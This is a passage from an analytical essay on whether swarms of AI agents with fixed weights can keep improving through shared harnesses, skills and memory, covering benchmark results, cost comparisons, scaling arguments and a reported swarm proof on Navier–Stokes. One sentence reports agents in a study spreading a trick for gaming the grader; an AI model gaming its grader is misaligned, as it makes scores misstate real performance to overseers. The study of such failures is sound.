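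Some tasks give agents more to build on than others. Proofs, fast programs and compact classifiers improve through many partial results, each of which can save the next agent hours. On one proof task, the best of ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0. The chance to build on partial results may also explain why sharing helped produce record-setting results in those studies, despite SwarmWorld's conclusion. On IFBench, agents working alone eventually found skills that were about as good, so copying could mainly save time. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stronger model, teams gained little on the tasks the model already did well.

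The studies also measure success differently. A team with one shared goal needs only one member to succeed, so most members can fail while trying unusual ideas. Jha and colleagues averaged results over all agents, and each agent had reason to copy a safe choice and leave the exploring to others.

### Pooling experience and merging changes

Two systems from 2026 let agents use one another's discoveries without making every agent copy the current leader. In one of them, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents pool their records, including code changes, logs and failed tasks. Each parent reads the whole pool, works out what to improve and produces one modified child, so the result is still two different agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each new agent learns only from its own parent's records.

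To choose the parents, the system ranks every agent in its archive:

rank score = success rate × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those solved by the four most similar agents. With invented numbers, an agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12. An agent that solves 50% but has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15, so it ranks higher.

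| Benchmark | Baseline without pooling | Group-Evolving Agents | Leading human-designed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% | 52.0% |

The baseline was a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 at the same point in their runs. The switch therefore explains part of their total improvement, such as the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but not the lead over the baseline. That lead may not come entirely from pooling, since the two systems also choose parents differently. The pooled agents also had more records to read, so they may have used more tokens than the same number of baseline agents. The comparison with human-designed harnesses is weaker still, because those ran on GPT-5.

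Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveNet*, deal with agents that serve different users. One user may need database queries and another may need bug fixes, so an edit that helps one can harm the other. EvolveNet repeats the following round:

1. Send the same harness to every user's agents.
2. Let each group improve its copy on its own tasks.
3. Collect the changes, along with logs of which tasks each one fixed or broke.
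4. Have a model merge the changes into one harness. It applies generally useful edits everywhere, limits specialised ones to the kind of task they came from, and rejects the rest.
5. Test the merged harness on separate validation tasks. If it scores lower than the old one, revise it once, and keep the old one if it still does.

FORGE's broadcast copies the winner's whole memory, so a useful lesson in a losing agent's memory can disappear. EvolveNet instead merges the groups' harnesses, so it can keep one group's way of checking database queries and another's way of recovering from errors. In all five settings tested, which ranged from database queries to software engineering, the merged harness did better on held-out tasks than both the original harness and a procedure that selected the best single group's version.

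Nie and colleagues also work out how much two edits can lose by interfering with each other. The loss can't exceed twice the share of tasks that both edits affect. If two edits overlap on 0.5% of tasks, they lose at most 1 point, so edits that would add 4 and 3 points separately add at least 6 together. Edits that never affect the same task lose nothing, which is why EvolveNet restricts specialised edits to their own kind of task.

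The guarantee applies only to true performance, but EvolveNet judges a merged harness by its score on the validation tasks and accepts one that ties with the old harness. It can therefore accept a slightly harmful merge because of a lucky score.

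## Whether gains build up and survive comparison at equal cost

EvolveNet merges changes round after round, which is worthwhile only if each round adds to the gains from the last. A single before-and-after score doesn't show whether this happens, whether the gains carry over to held-out tasks, or whether they are larger than agents would get by using the same computation for more attempts.

### Improving the same agent twice

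In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran three agent optimizers for two rounds each on hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The optimizers were GEPA, which edited only prompts; Meta-Harness, which edited harness code; and RELAI-VCL, from RELAI.ai, where all three researchers work. Each optimizer started from the same agent, running on GPT-5.5.

In the first phase, each method could run the agent up to 200 times on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the improved agents on those tasks and on 10 new ones. In the second phase, each method had another 200 runs to improve its own agent on all 22 tasks. Scores for the 10 new tasks alone can be calculated from the other scores.

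| Agent | 12 practice tasks, after phase 1 | 10 new tasks, after phase 1 | All 22, after phase 1 | All 22, after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | – |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

After the first phase, GEPA's agent did worse on the new tasks than the original agent. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular practice tasks. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished, and these helped most on the new tasks. But in the second phase, every new version it produced did worse than the agent it already had, and its final agent scored 59.1%.

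RELAI-VCL was the only method that both helped on new tasks and improved further in the second phase. It rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do, and Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that this rule also filters out narrow shortcuts. The experiment can't confirm this, because RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the harness than the other methods.

The differences are also small. The researchers ran each of the 22 tasks only twice, for a total of 44 attempts. Of those 44, GEPA's shortfall was one attempt and RELAI-VCL's second-phase gain was two. The final test also used the same tasks as the second phase, so we don't know whether the second-phase gains carry over to new tasks.

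Longer runs have given mixed results. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell in a four-round experiment from the benchmark SkillLearnBench. *Library Drift* describes a 100-round run on hard problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. The system retired skills that gave poor results, limited how many were active and gave agents guidance on writing new ones. The pass rate on held-out problems rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the late rounds, so gains can last for many rounds when a system also removes bad skills.

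Bad lessons can also build up. In the web experiments by Ye and colleagues, a map site sometimes failed to load, and an agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a globe. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier the lesson entered the memory, the more often later tasks used it.

Other lessons involved actions that weren't possible in the test, such as calling a programming interface when the agent had only a browser. The researchers gave the memory writer the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions. In one shuffled task order, this raised the success rate with the ReasoningBank memory from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% agents achieved without memory.

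### How much of a gain carries over to new tasks

Even without a second round, an improved skill may fit its practice tasks too closely. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured this in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, using one model on six benchmarks. On each benchmark, they tested five methods that repeatedly revise a skill and a sixth in which the model writes it once, for a total of 36 final skills. The test tasks were of the same kind as the practice tasks, such as new spreadsheets or bugs in other projects.

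Of the 36 skills, 21 raised the score on practice tasks. Only 5 of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower on the test tasks than it did with no skill. The winner's curse may account for some of the missing gain.

Two edits from one run show how a skill can become too specific. An early edit had the agent check that all required files existed and that tables had the right number of rows and columns. It raised the practice score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. A later edit had the agent create a summary file for every task, instead of only when the task required one. The practice score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

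A language model that read only the finished skills ranked 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as the test results. It was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit, and expected both of these edits to do harm. Reading skills may therefore help a system choose between finished versions, but the system still has to test each change.

Piao and colleagues propose keeping a general guide on how to write skills and using it to write a new skill for each task. This beat the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points on six benchmarks. Unlike the other methods, their system made an extra model call for each task, checked its answer and could retry once, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

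Gains can also shrink when the new tasks differ more from the old ones, as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports for agents tested on trading data. The agents produced some changes that helped a lot on held-out tasks, but the changes the system selected consistently helped less than the best ones available.

Changes to a harness can also help on held-out tasks. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the nine had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours and could test its changes on 160 tasks. The researchers then tested its final version of the harness on 448 other tasks.

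| Harness | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The overall gains were 16.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.1 for Opus 4.8. Sol gained 32.8 points on search tasks, which make up 40% of the overall score, so they account for about 13 of its 16.6 points. The starting harness could only run commands and submit an answer. Sol added tools to search the web and clean up the pages. Much of the gain therefore came from adding missing web tools, and an agent that already had them would have less to gain.

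The benchmark also favours large gains because Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher. Of 2,329 candidate tasks, they removed 397 that didn't show this pattern, then gave preference to those that showed it most strongly.

Most editors stopped before round 20 because they produced invalid code or repeated the same reasoning. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 found good harnesses quickly but often made them worse later. Still, doubling the budget from 24 to 48 hours and from 10 to 20 rounds raised the held-out scores of both editors tested. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

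In most of these tests, one model improved the harness of another, so a stronger editor could pass on knowledge that the weaker model lacked. GLM-5.2 also edited its own harness, raising its overall score from 38.0 to 48.4. This is better evidence of self-improvement, although the comparison was still with the starting harness, not with repeated attempts at each task.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

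Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and gave every method a budget of five runs per task. They improved the harness with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the method that records a prediction with each edit.

The table averages the results for the three models. In the middle column, the agents had no access to the benchmark's tests and had to judge their own work. In the last column, they could use the tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

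| Use of the budget | No access to tests | Access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One run with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, then choose one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Improve one harness for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Improve a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, five rounds of improvement left the shared harness at 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%. That difference is only about 4 of 534 attempts, so it doesn't show that AHE did harm. Making five attempts instead and letting the model choose the best reached 72.3%.

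With the tests, a single attempt in the improved harness solved 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.6% in the original. AHE also made five attempts at each task along the way, and at least one succeeded on 79.0% of tasks. Five attempts in the original harness solved 82.0%, so most of AHE's apparent gain came from making more attempts.

This comparison could still be unfair to AHE, because a better harness also helps with later tasks, while extra attempts help only with the current one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore had AHE learn from 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Doubling the budget to ten rounds didn't help Opus 4.6 either, whose score went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

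The edits were reasonable, but most of them recorded facts about particular tasks, such as which version of a program to install. A capable agent can often discover these facts in a single attempt. The hardest tasks required reasoning that the edits didn't improve, and the growing instructions took up more of the context window.

The researchers averaged only two runs per model, and they switched off the part of AHE that searches outside sources for ideas. Terminal-Bench may also be a poor test for gains, because an agent with only a shell tool already solves most of the tasks its model can solve.

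Improving the harness helped much more in unfamiliar games. Agents had up to 2,000 moves to work out the rules and win each of the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The score compares the number of moves an agent needs with the number a person needs.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

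In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that it kept misreading. With memory alone, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it completed all six levels in 256 moves. On average, agents used each tool they wrote about ten times per game, which spread the work of writing it over those uses.

However, the budget limited only moves. Thinking, reading the screen and running tools didn't count, so agents that wrote tools may have used much more computation. The researchers also ran five longer games with a limit of 12 hours, which is closer to equal cost. The gains there were smaller: Opus 4.8 went from 48.3 to 54.7, and GPT-5.4 went from 45.9 to 49.8.

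Both sets of games reward adaptation to one environment. If an agent writes a tool on level 2 of a game and the tool helps on level 5, that is a real gain that builds on earlier work, but the experiments didn't test whether the tools help in other games.

### What a fortyfold rise can show

The most striking reported rise is in *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant. A network of agents ran a simulated amusement park in a benchmark called Mini Amusement Parks. Each episode lasts 100 simulated days, with one decision per day, such as building a ride or hiring a cleaner. Over seven episodes, the reward rose from 12,121 to 483,019 while the models, prompts and code stayed the same.

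Six specialist agents suggest actions, and a coordinator chooses one. Ordinary code checks the costs and the game's rules before the action takes effect. The agents follow written playbooks, which improve as follows:

1. Before each episode, a separate group of planning agents compares the best episode so far with the latest one. It writes a plan and up to three new strategies to try.
2. For each strategy, it states in advance which result would confirm it and which would disprove it.
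3. After the episode, the planning agents compare these conditions with the game's log. They add confirmed strategies to the playbooks and record disproved ones so that nobody proposes them again.
4. The plan from the best episode stays in place until another episode beats it.

This design addresses several problems that stop gains from building up by keeping complete results, recording failures and protecting good plans from later mistakes. For example, when the reward fell from 331,642 in episode 5 to 195,812 in episode 6, the system returned to the episode 5 plan, added the strategies it had confirmed, and reached 483,019 in episode 7.

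Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, since the later scores Cognizant reports are all at least 16 times the first. But the fortyfold figure compares two single episodes, and the fall in episode 6 suggests that results can vary widely. A plan also becomes the one to beat after a single good episode, which may have been lucky.

The game also makes the ratio look larger, because a park can reinvest its earnings and small improvements compound. A hypothetical business that grows by 8% a day would be about 44 times as large after 100 days as one that grows by 4%, so a fortyfold reward doesn't mean that the agents' decisions were forty times as good.

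Cognizant reports only one chain of episodes, run with its own software and a starting playbook that people wrote. It doesn't report a second chain, a set of episodes without the learned playbooks, or a test on a different task. The result shows that a network with fixed weights can score much higher after several episodes without human edits between them, but not how much of the rise came from memory or whether another chain would do as well. A simple next step would be to play ten episodes with the first playbooks and ten with the last, with learning turned off.

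### When later uses repay the search

An improved artifact can cost a lot to find but little to use. This gives it a possible advantage over repeated attempts, which cost the same extra amount on every task. If both methods solve the same share of tasks, the number of uses needed to recover the cost is:

uses needed = one-time cost / saving per task

In Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's editing cost over $500 per run, excluding the cost of testing its changes. Each of its 20 rounds needed 224 attempts because some of the 160 tasks had to be run three times, for a total of 4,480 attempts.

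As an invented example, suppose the editing costs $500 and each attempt costs $0.10. Testing then adds $448, for a one-time cost of $948. If one attempt with the new harness works as well as five with the old one, the new harness saves $0.40 per task. The search pays for itself after 948 / 0.40 = 2,370 tasks.

| Later tasks | New harness, cost per task including the search | Five attempts, cost per task |
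|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9.58 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 | $1.05 | $0.50 |
| 2,370 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.19 | $0.50 |

A swarm of 1,000 agents sharing the harness can reach this point quickly, because each agent has to do only two or three tasks. Using a cheaper editor only partly reduces the expense, because the tests still cost money. In Evo-Bench, GLM-5.2's editing cost less than $40, but with the same testing bill the search would still need about 1,220 uses to pay for itself.

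Better search methods can also reduce the one-time cost of writing and revising skills. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) compares its method with SkillOpt, which edits a single skill document. When both methods received only pass-or-fail feedback on their attempts, the *EvoSkill v2* method matched SkillOpt on held-out spreadsheet tasks and beat it on banking tasks, at a fraction of SkillOpt's one-time cost.

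The search never recovers its cost if the artifact doesn't help on new tasks, as happened with AHE on the 34 held-out tasks. The cost per use also rises if some searches fail, or if the artifact becomes outdated because a website or model changes. For example, a search that needs 2,370 tasks to recover its cost won't do so if the company replaces the harness after 1,000.

### What an adequate test would contain

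*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what researchers should settle before the agents start improving anything: the goal, the actions agents may take, the budget, the data they may see and the method of evaluation. The budget should include editing, testing and failed searches, since any of these can take more of it than using the finished artifact does.

The researchers would then save a copy of the artifacts after each generation and give the copies to new agents. Those agents should work on tasks that no generation has used for practice or to choose between versions. The tasks should also let the agents reuse what the artifacts contain. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) describes how to arrange this by linking tasks that need the same operation, such as a search strategy or a debugging procedure, even if their subjects differ.

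Several comparison groups would help to explain any gain:

| Comparison group | What it would mean if this group did as well |
|---|---|
| New agents with no inherited artifacts and the same budget per task | The artifacts don't help |
| Agents that spend the search budget on more attempts | The gain came from extra computation |
| New agents with artifacts from the first generation only | Later generations added nothing |
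| New agents with artifacts that the system rewrote but selected at random | Selection didn't help |

For the second group, the answer depends on how often people will use the artifact, so researchers should report the comparison for several different numbers of later tasks. They should repeat the whole process, not just the final test. Ye and colleagues also recommend changing the order of the tasks between runs.

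None of the studies here includes all of these comparisons, and cost is one likely reason. Zeng and colleagues estimated that detecting a typical difference of 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench takes 23 runs of each method. If each of those runs had two phases of 200 agent runs, as in Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi's study, each method would need 9,200 agent runs before any final tests.

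## How far a fixed model can be carried

Tests like these are expensive, so most experiments end long before a swarm stops improving. Estimates of how much a swarm could improve with fixed models therefore rest largely on an analogy with human culture and on extrapolation from small swarms.

### The argument from human culture

People can do far more today than they could 10,000 years ago, although their brains have hardly changed. A commenter on *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a post on the forum LessWrong about self-copying malware, applies this to AI. A swarm could try many harnesses, prompts and shared tools without changing its weights, and the commenter thinks this might even lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves faster and faster.

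A longer version appeared in *Science*, in an essay by James Evans and colleagues. In a reply, the network scientist Petter Holme says the essay argues that people together solve problems that no individual could, so AI agents should become collectively superintelligent too (Holme, 2026, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*). Holme considers this a story that the AI industry likes to tell. Groups can also be stupid, as in Bakker's fully visible swarms, where one agent's trick for gaming the grader spread to nearly all 32 agents.

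The argument depends on three premises:

1. Human abilities grew through culture while the brain stayed much the same.
2. Agents can store what they learn and pass it on.
3. Copies of an agent are cheap, so a swarm can be far larger than any human research field.

**Brains and weights.** Another commenter objected to the first premise, saying that a brain is nothing like a frozen set of weights because people learn throughout their lives and only the brain's architecture stays roughly constant. The first commenter accepted the correction. A student who works through a calculus textbook can later solve problems without it, but an agent with fixed weights has to load the relevant pages again in every session.

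An agent can sometimes gain as much from reading records as from experience. In Liu's small worlds, new agents with the full records of earlier lives did about as well as an agent that had played those lives itself. In other experiments, though, training added something that text didn't. In the work by Lee, Xu and colleagues, a trained model did better than an untrained one with the same workflows, and most of the speed-up on SIA's chip task came only after training. The untrained model hadn't found SIA's fast program, but that program is a file any agent can now run, so what a model learns through training can end up in an artifact.

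**Storing and passing on.** The second premise is true of files, which computers copy perfectly, but less true of knowledge. Liu's chains lost 19% to 48% of what a single agent gained from experience, mostly because the notes left things out. The LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies of one model should work together better than people do, since each can understand what the others write. In reply, a reader reported sometimes not understanding their own code from the night before. Two sessions of the same model have a similar problem if one has context that the other lacks.

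The same reader doubted that separately trained copies could be merged, because training on one task slightly damages performance on others. This problem is much easier to avoid with artifacts than with weights. EvolveNet could merge several groups' harnesses by limiting each specialised edit to the tasks it helped.

Copies of a model cost less than human researchers, but they start out alike. Without the different training and hunches that researchers bring, the copies are likely to try similar ideas and miss the same mistakes. Giving them different instructions and separate stores of notes can add some variety.

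More copies also can't shorten a chain of discoveries that depend on one another. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where an agent can start a step only after the steps it depends on are complete. As an invented example, suppose a task has 1,000 one-hour steps and its longest chain has 50 steps. One agent needs 1,000 hours. Whether there are 20 agents or 10,000, they need at least 50 hours.

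Chai scores swarms both by the share of steps they finish and by the most valuable step they reach. Extra agents can raise the share finished by working on side branches, but they can't reach a valuable step at the end of a long chain until the earlier steps are done. Cumulative culture consists largely of such chains, so a million agents working for a day are a poor substitute for a thousand generations. But agent generations are very short. Each of Carlini's 16 agent slots went through about 125 sessions in two weeks.

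### Bringing out an ability or adding knowledge

One argument for a low ceiling is that artifacts only bring out what the model can already do. A prompt that tells an agent to check its work may raise its score a lot, but the agent already knew how to check. The single rules that reproduced most of the large gains studied by Zeng, Lan and colleagues were often of this kind. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote skills before attempting a task, with no new experience to draw on, did worse than agents without skills.

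Artifacts can also hold facts that no amount of thought would produce. Suppose a factory has an old press with eight unlabelled switches, and it starts only if someone presses them in the right order. There are 40,320 possible orders, and someone chose this one at random after the model's training ended. An agent experiments and notices that each correct switch clicks, while wrong ones do nothing. It finds the order in at most 36 presses and writes it down:

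"Listen for a click after each switch. The order is 4, 1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 6, 5."

The first sentence reminds later agents of a method they might have thought of on their own, while the second contains knowledge the model could not have had.

Researchers could separate the two by simulating many presses, each with its own random switch order, and letting one group of agents explore them and leave notes. New agents would then submit an order without touching the switches, or explore the press with only a few switch presses.

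| What the new agent gets | Submitting an order, no exploring | Exploring, with few presses |
|---|---|---|
| No note | Guesses | Succeeds if it thinks of listening |
| A note from another press | Guesses, or fails by trusting the wrong order | Can use the method if it ignores the order |
| A note from the same press | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If a note from another press helps as much as the right note, the gain comes from the method. If only the right note helps, the gain comes from the stored fact. An agent that submits 100 different orders without a note has only a 0.25% chance of including the correct order, so extra attempts can't replace the note.

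On ordinary tasks, researchers can't randomise the facts so neatly, but they can still give agents without the artifact many more attempts. If such an agent solves a problem 2% of the time, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed with probability:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If any of 100 attempts without the artifact succeeds, the model could already solve the problem, and an artifact that raises the success rate to 50% makes an existing ability reliable. If all 100 fail, the artifact may have added something new, though the model could also have a success rate of 1 in 1,000, which 100 attempts would probably miss. If the agents without the artifact can look up or discover the fact it supplies, the test measures how quickly they can find it.

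Liu's worlds come close to this design because Liu invented their rules for the experiment. The model that vetted the worlds almost never reached the goal without a note, but nearly always did with a note that stated the rules. Text can therefore give a fixed model knowledge it lacked. However, Liu wrote that note, and chains of agents recovered only part of its contents.

Tools make "what the model can already do" harder to define. GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading symbols in a game until it wrote a program to compare them pixel by pixel. The program did not improve the model's own visual perception, but it let the agent do something it had failed at before. If writing the program counts as something the model could already do, then so does every discovery made by a fixed model, including ones that took hundreds of agents and many generations. Nakata and Takezawa found the same ambiguity in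 the claim that a culture exceeds what an individual "could" invent.

A more useful question is whether agents can take the next step from the best artifacts they have. A model that would never get from step 0 to step 20 in one session may still get there if each session completes one step and saves the result. The system reaches its ceiling when even repeated attempts no longer produce a next step. Carlini's compiler seemed close to that point when new fixes kept breaking existing functionality.

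The context window can impose a lower ceiling, because agents must find and read an artifact before it helps them. Exhaustive documentation hardly helped in SkillsBench, and the unchecked skill library that Shang and colleagues tested became less useful as it grew. Code partly avoids this limit, because an agent can run a 100,000-line compiler with one command without reading its code. Libraries of reliable programs may therefore keep growing for longer than libraries of advice.

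### How much a harness is worth

*How good is your harness?* finds that the choice of harness matters about as much as the choice of model. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench scores differ by almost 24 points between two harnesses, which can be more than the difference between competing models.

The harness may matter as much as the weights between models released around the same time, but the weights have mattered more across a year or more of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 with only a shell tool beat the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even after the Darwin Gödel Machine had made 80 rounds of changes to Sonnet's harness.

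*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* reports that mid-tier models gain most from improved harnesses. A likely reason is that weak models can't use the additions well, while strong ones already do much of what the additions call for. But a model can be mid-tier on one task and weak on another. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained 34.2 points when it could change its memory, skills, tools and rules, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Terra. The games were hard enough that even Opus had plenty of room to improve.

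If this explanation is right, a fixed model gains most on tasks just beyond what it can do unaided. Later models can then do those tasks with less help, and some of the old artifacts become unnecessary. Mollick, who teaches management, describes an example in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026). He had expected that people would need to design how groups of agents divide their work, much as they design companies, but newer models turned out to do it themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that developers would increasingly train models for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts.

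Gains from training don't count as gains by a fixed model. But a new model that organises itself well may get further with its own artifacts than the old one did, so each new set of weights could raise the best performance the system can reach as well as its starting performance.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam makes the most direct argument against relying on very large swarms. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that more agents can get through a list of problems sooner, but help much less with problems that are too hard for a few agents. On those problems, the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may even stop.

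Naam plots results from experiments with parallel agents beside the curves assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. To make them comparable, he counts each curve's gain from one to ten agents as one unit. The experimental curves are already far lower at 100 agents, and at a billion they are lower by many orders of magnitude.

Such a gap can arise if, for example, one curve adds the same amount of output with every tenfold increase in agents, while another grows with the square root of the number of agents. These curves are illustrations, not the ones Naam fitted.

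| Number of agents | Gain if each tenfold increase adds the same | Gain if output grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 1 million | 6 | 462 |
| 1 billion | 9 | about 14,600 |

The curves differ by a factor of two at 100 agents and more than a thousand at a billion. Experiments with at most a few hundred agents are therefore weak evidence either way about the largest swarms, unless we have an independent reason to trust the shape of the curve. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and that the returns could change.

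When agents work separately, each additional agent helps less. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for teams, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above it. Agents that communicate can do better by raising the average, but the studies of teams disagree about whether this advantage keeps growing as teams get larger.

Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This shows that a large increase in AI activity can produce much less than it seems to. The figures are weaker evidence about what agents can discover, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips a company has.

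The philosopher Toby Ord had made a more hopeful estimate a few weeks earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, that Ord treats swarms as another way to apply computation to a fixed model. If N agents each use a certain number of tokens, they do about as well as one agent that uses N^λ times as many. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if no effort is wasted and 0 if extra agents add nothing. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people on a large project tend to get in one another's way.

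Ord estimates that ten agents do as well as one agent given 3 to 5 times as many tokens as each of them uses, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70. In one case, a swarm of four needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent, but only half as many each, so it could finish in half the time. If Ord's estimate held for each tenfold increase in swarm size, 10,000 agents would do as well as one agent given 81 to 625 times as many tokens (3⁴ to 5⁴).

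This doesn't necessarily conflict with Naam's curves. Ord compares amounts of computation, while Naam's curves show scores, and a swarm can use computation effectively while its scores rise slowly, because extra computation itself brings diminishing returns. Suppose a single agent's score rises by 10 points whenever it uses ten times as many tokens. Ten agents, equivalent to one agent using 3 to 5 times as many tokens, would then raise the score by about 5 to 7 points, and a hundred agents would raise it by 10 to 14. Each further tenfold increase in agents would add the same 5 to 7 points.

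The disagreement is mainly about the implications. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, and Clark expects better coordination to increase the returns further. Naam concludes that without a breakthrough in how agents divide problems, even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated discoveries on the hardest problems. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, wrote in his introduction that he wasn't sure how much this matters while the underlying models keep improving. In November, Smith (2026) questioned in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* whether the debate should centre on such an explosion at all.

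Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models a ceiling on how well research can run in parallel. In the model, new technology can raise that ceiling, and the outcome depends partly on how fast it does. Carlini's test program raised the ceiling on a small scale by letting 16 agents stuck on the same bug work in parallel again. If agents could regularly build such tools without relying on a person, the returns to adding more agents would improve over time.

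Naam's argument is also mostly about agents that run at the same time. In the retention formula from the first section, a larger swarm may raise the number of new points each generation adds, but the limit also depends on how much each generation keeps of what it inherits. Diminishing returns to swarm size therefore don't show for how many generations a swarm can keep making useful improvements with the same model.

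### The swarm that solved Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, a swarm of about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The agents proved that it need not, because the fluid's speed can grow without bound in a finite time, even under a smooth outside force. The proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof.

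OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company put agents running on an unreleased model into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Agents could send messages within their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Other groups worked on other problems, including a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours.

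OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in their prompts. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the final proof had received such guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler group started no earlier than those agents, the two results were at most 38 hours apart.

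Agents therefore did build on one another's results, through messages and through findings that people and Codex passed between groups. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the staff's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The Euler solution is also a real example of a stored discovery that was new to the model when the agents found it. It was within the model's reach, since agents running on that model had produced it, but later agents could start from it without spending another 50 hours finding it.

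OpenAI's published account doesn't show how much this inheritance contributed. Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. The account doesn't identify which messages or insights led to the proof, and there was no control group that worked without the Euler solution or without ideas from other groups.

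The weights also changed during the project, because the model was still in training and OpenAI switched the agents to a better version when one became available. After the Euler result, the effort had more agents, new information and better weights, and any of these could have made the difference.

The agents also built on a great deal of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method adds infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the total breaks down. By 2023 they had used it to prove a breakdown for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined outside force was too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize problem. The swarm took the remaining step, an extraordinary one for AI, by making that force smooth.

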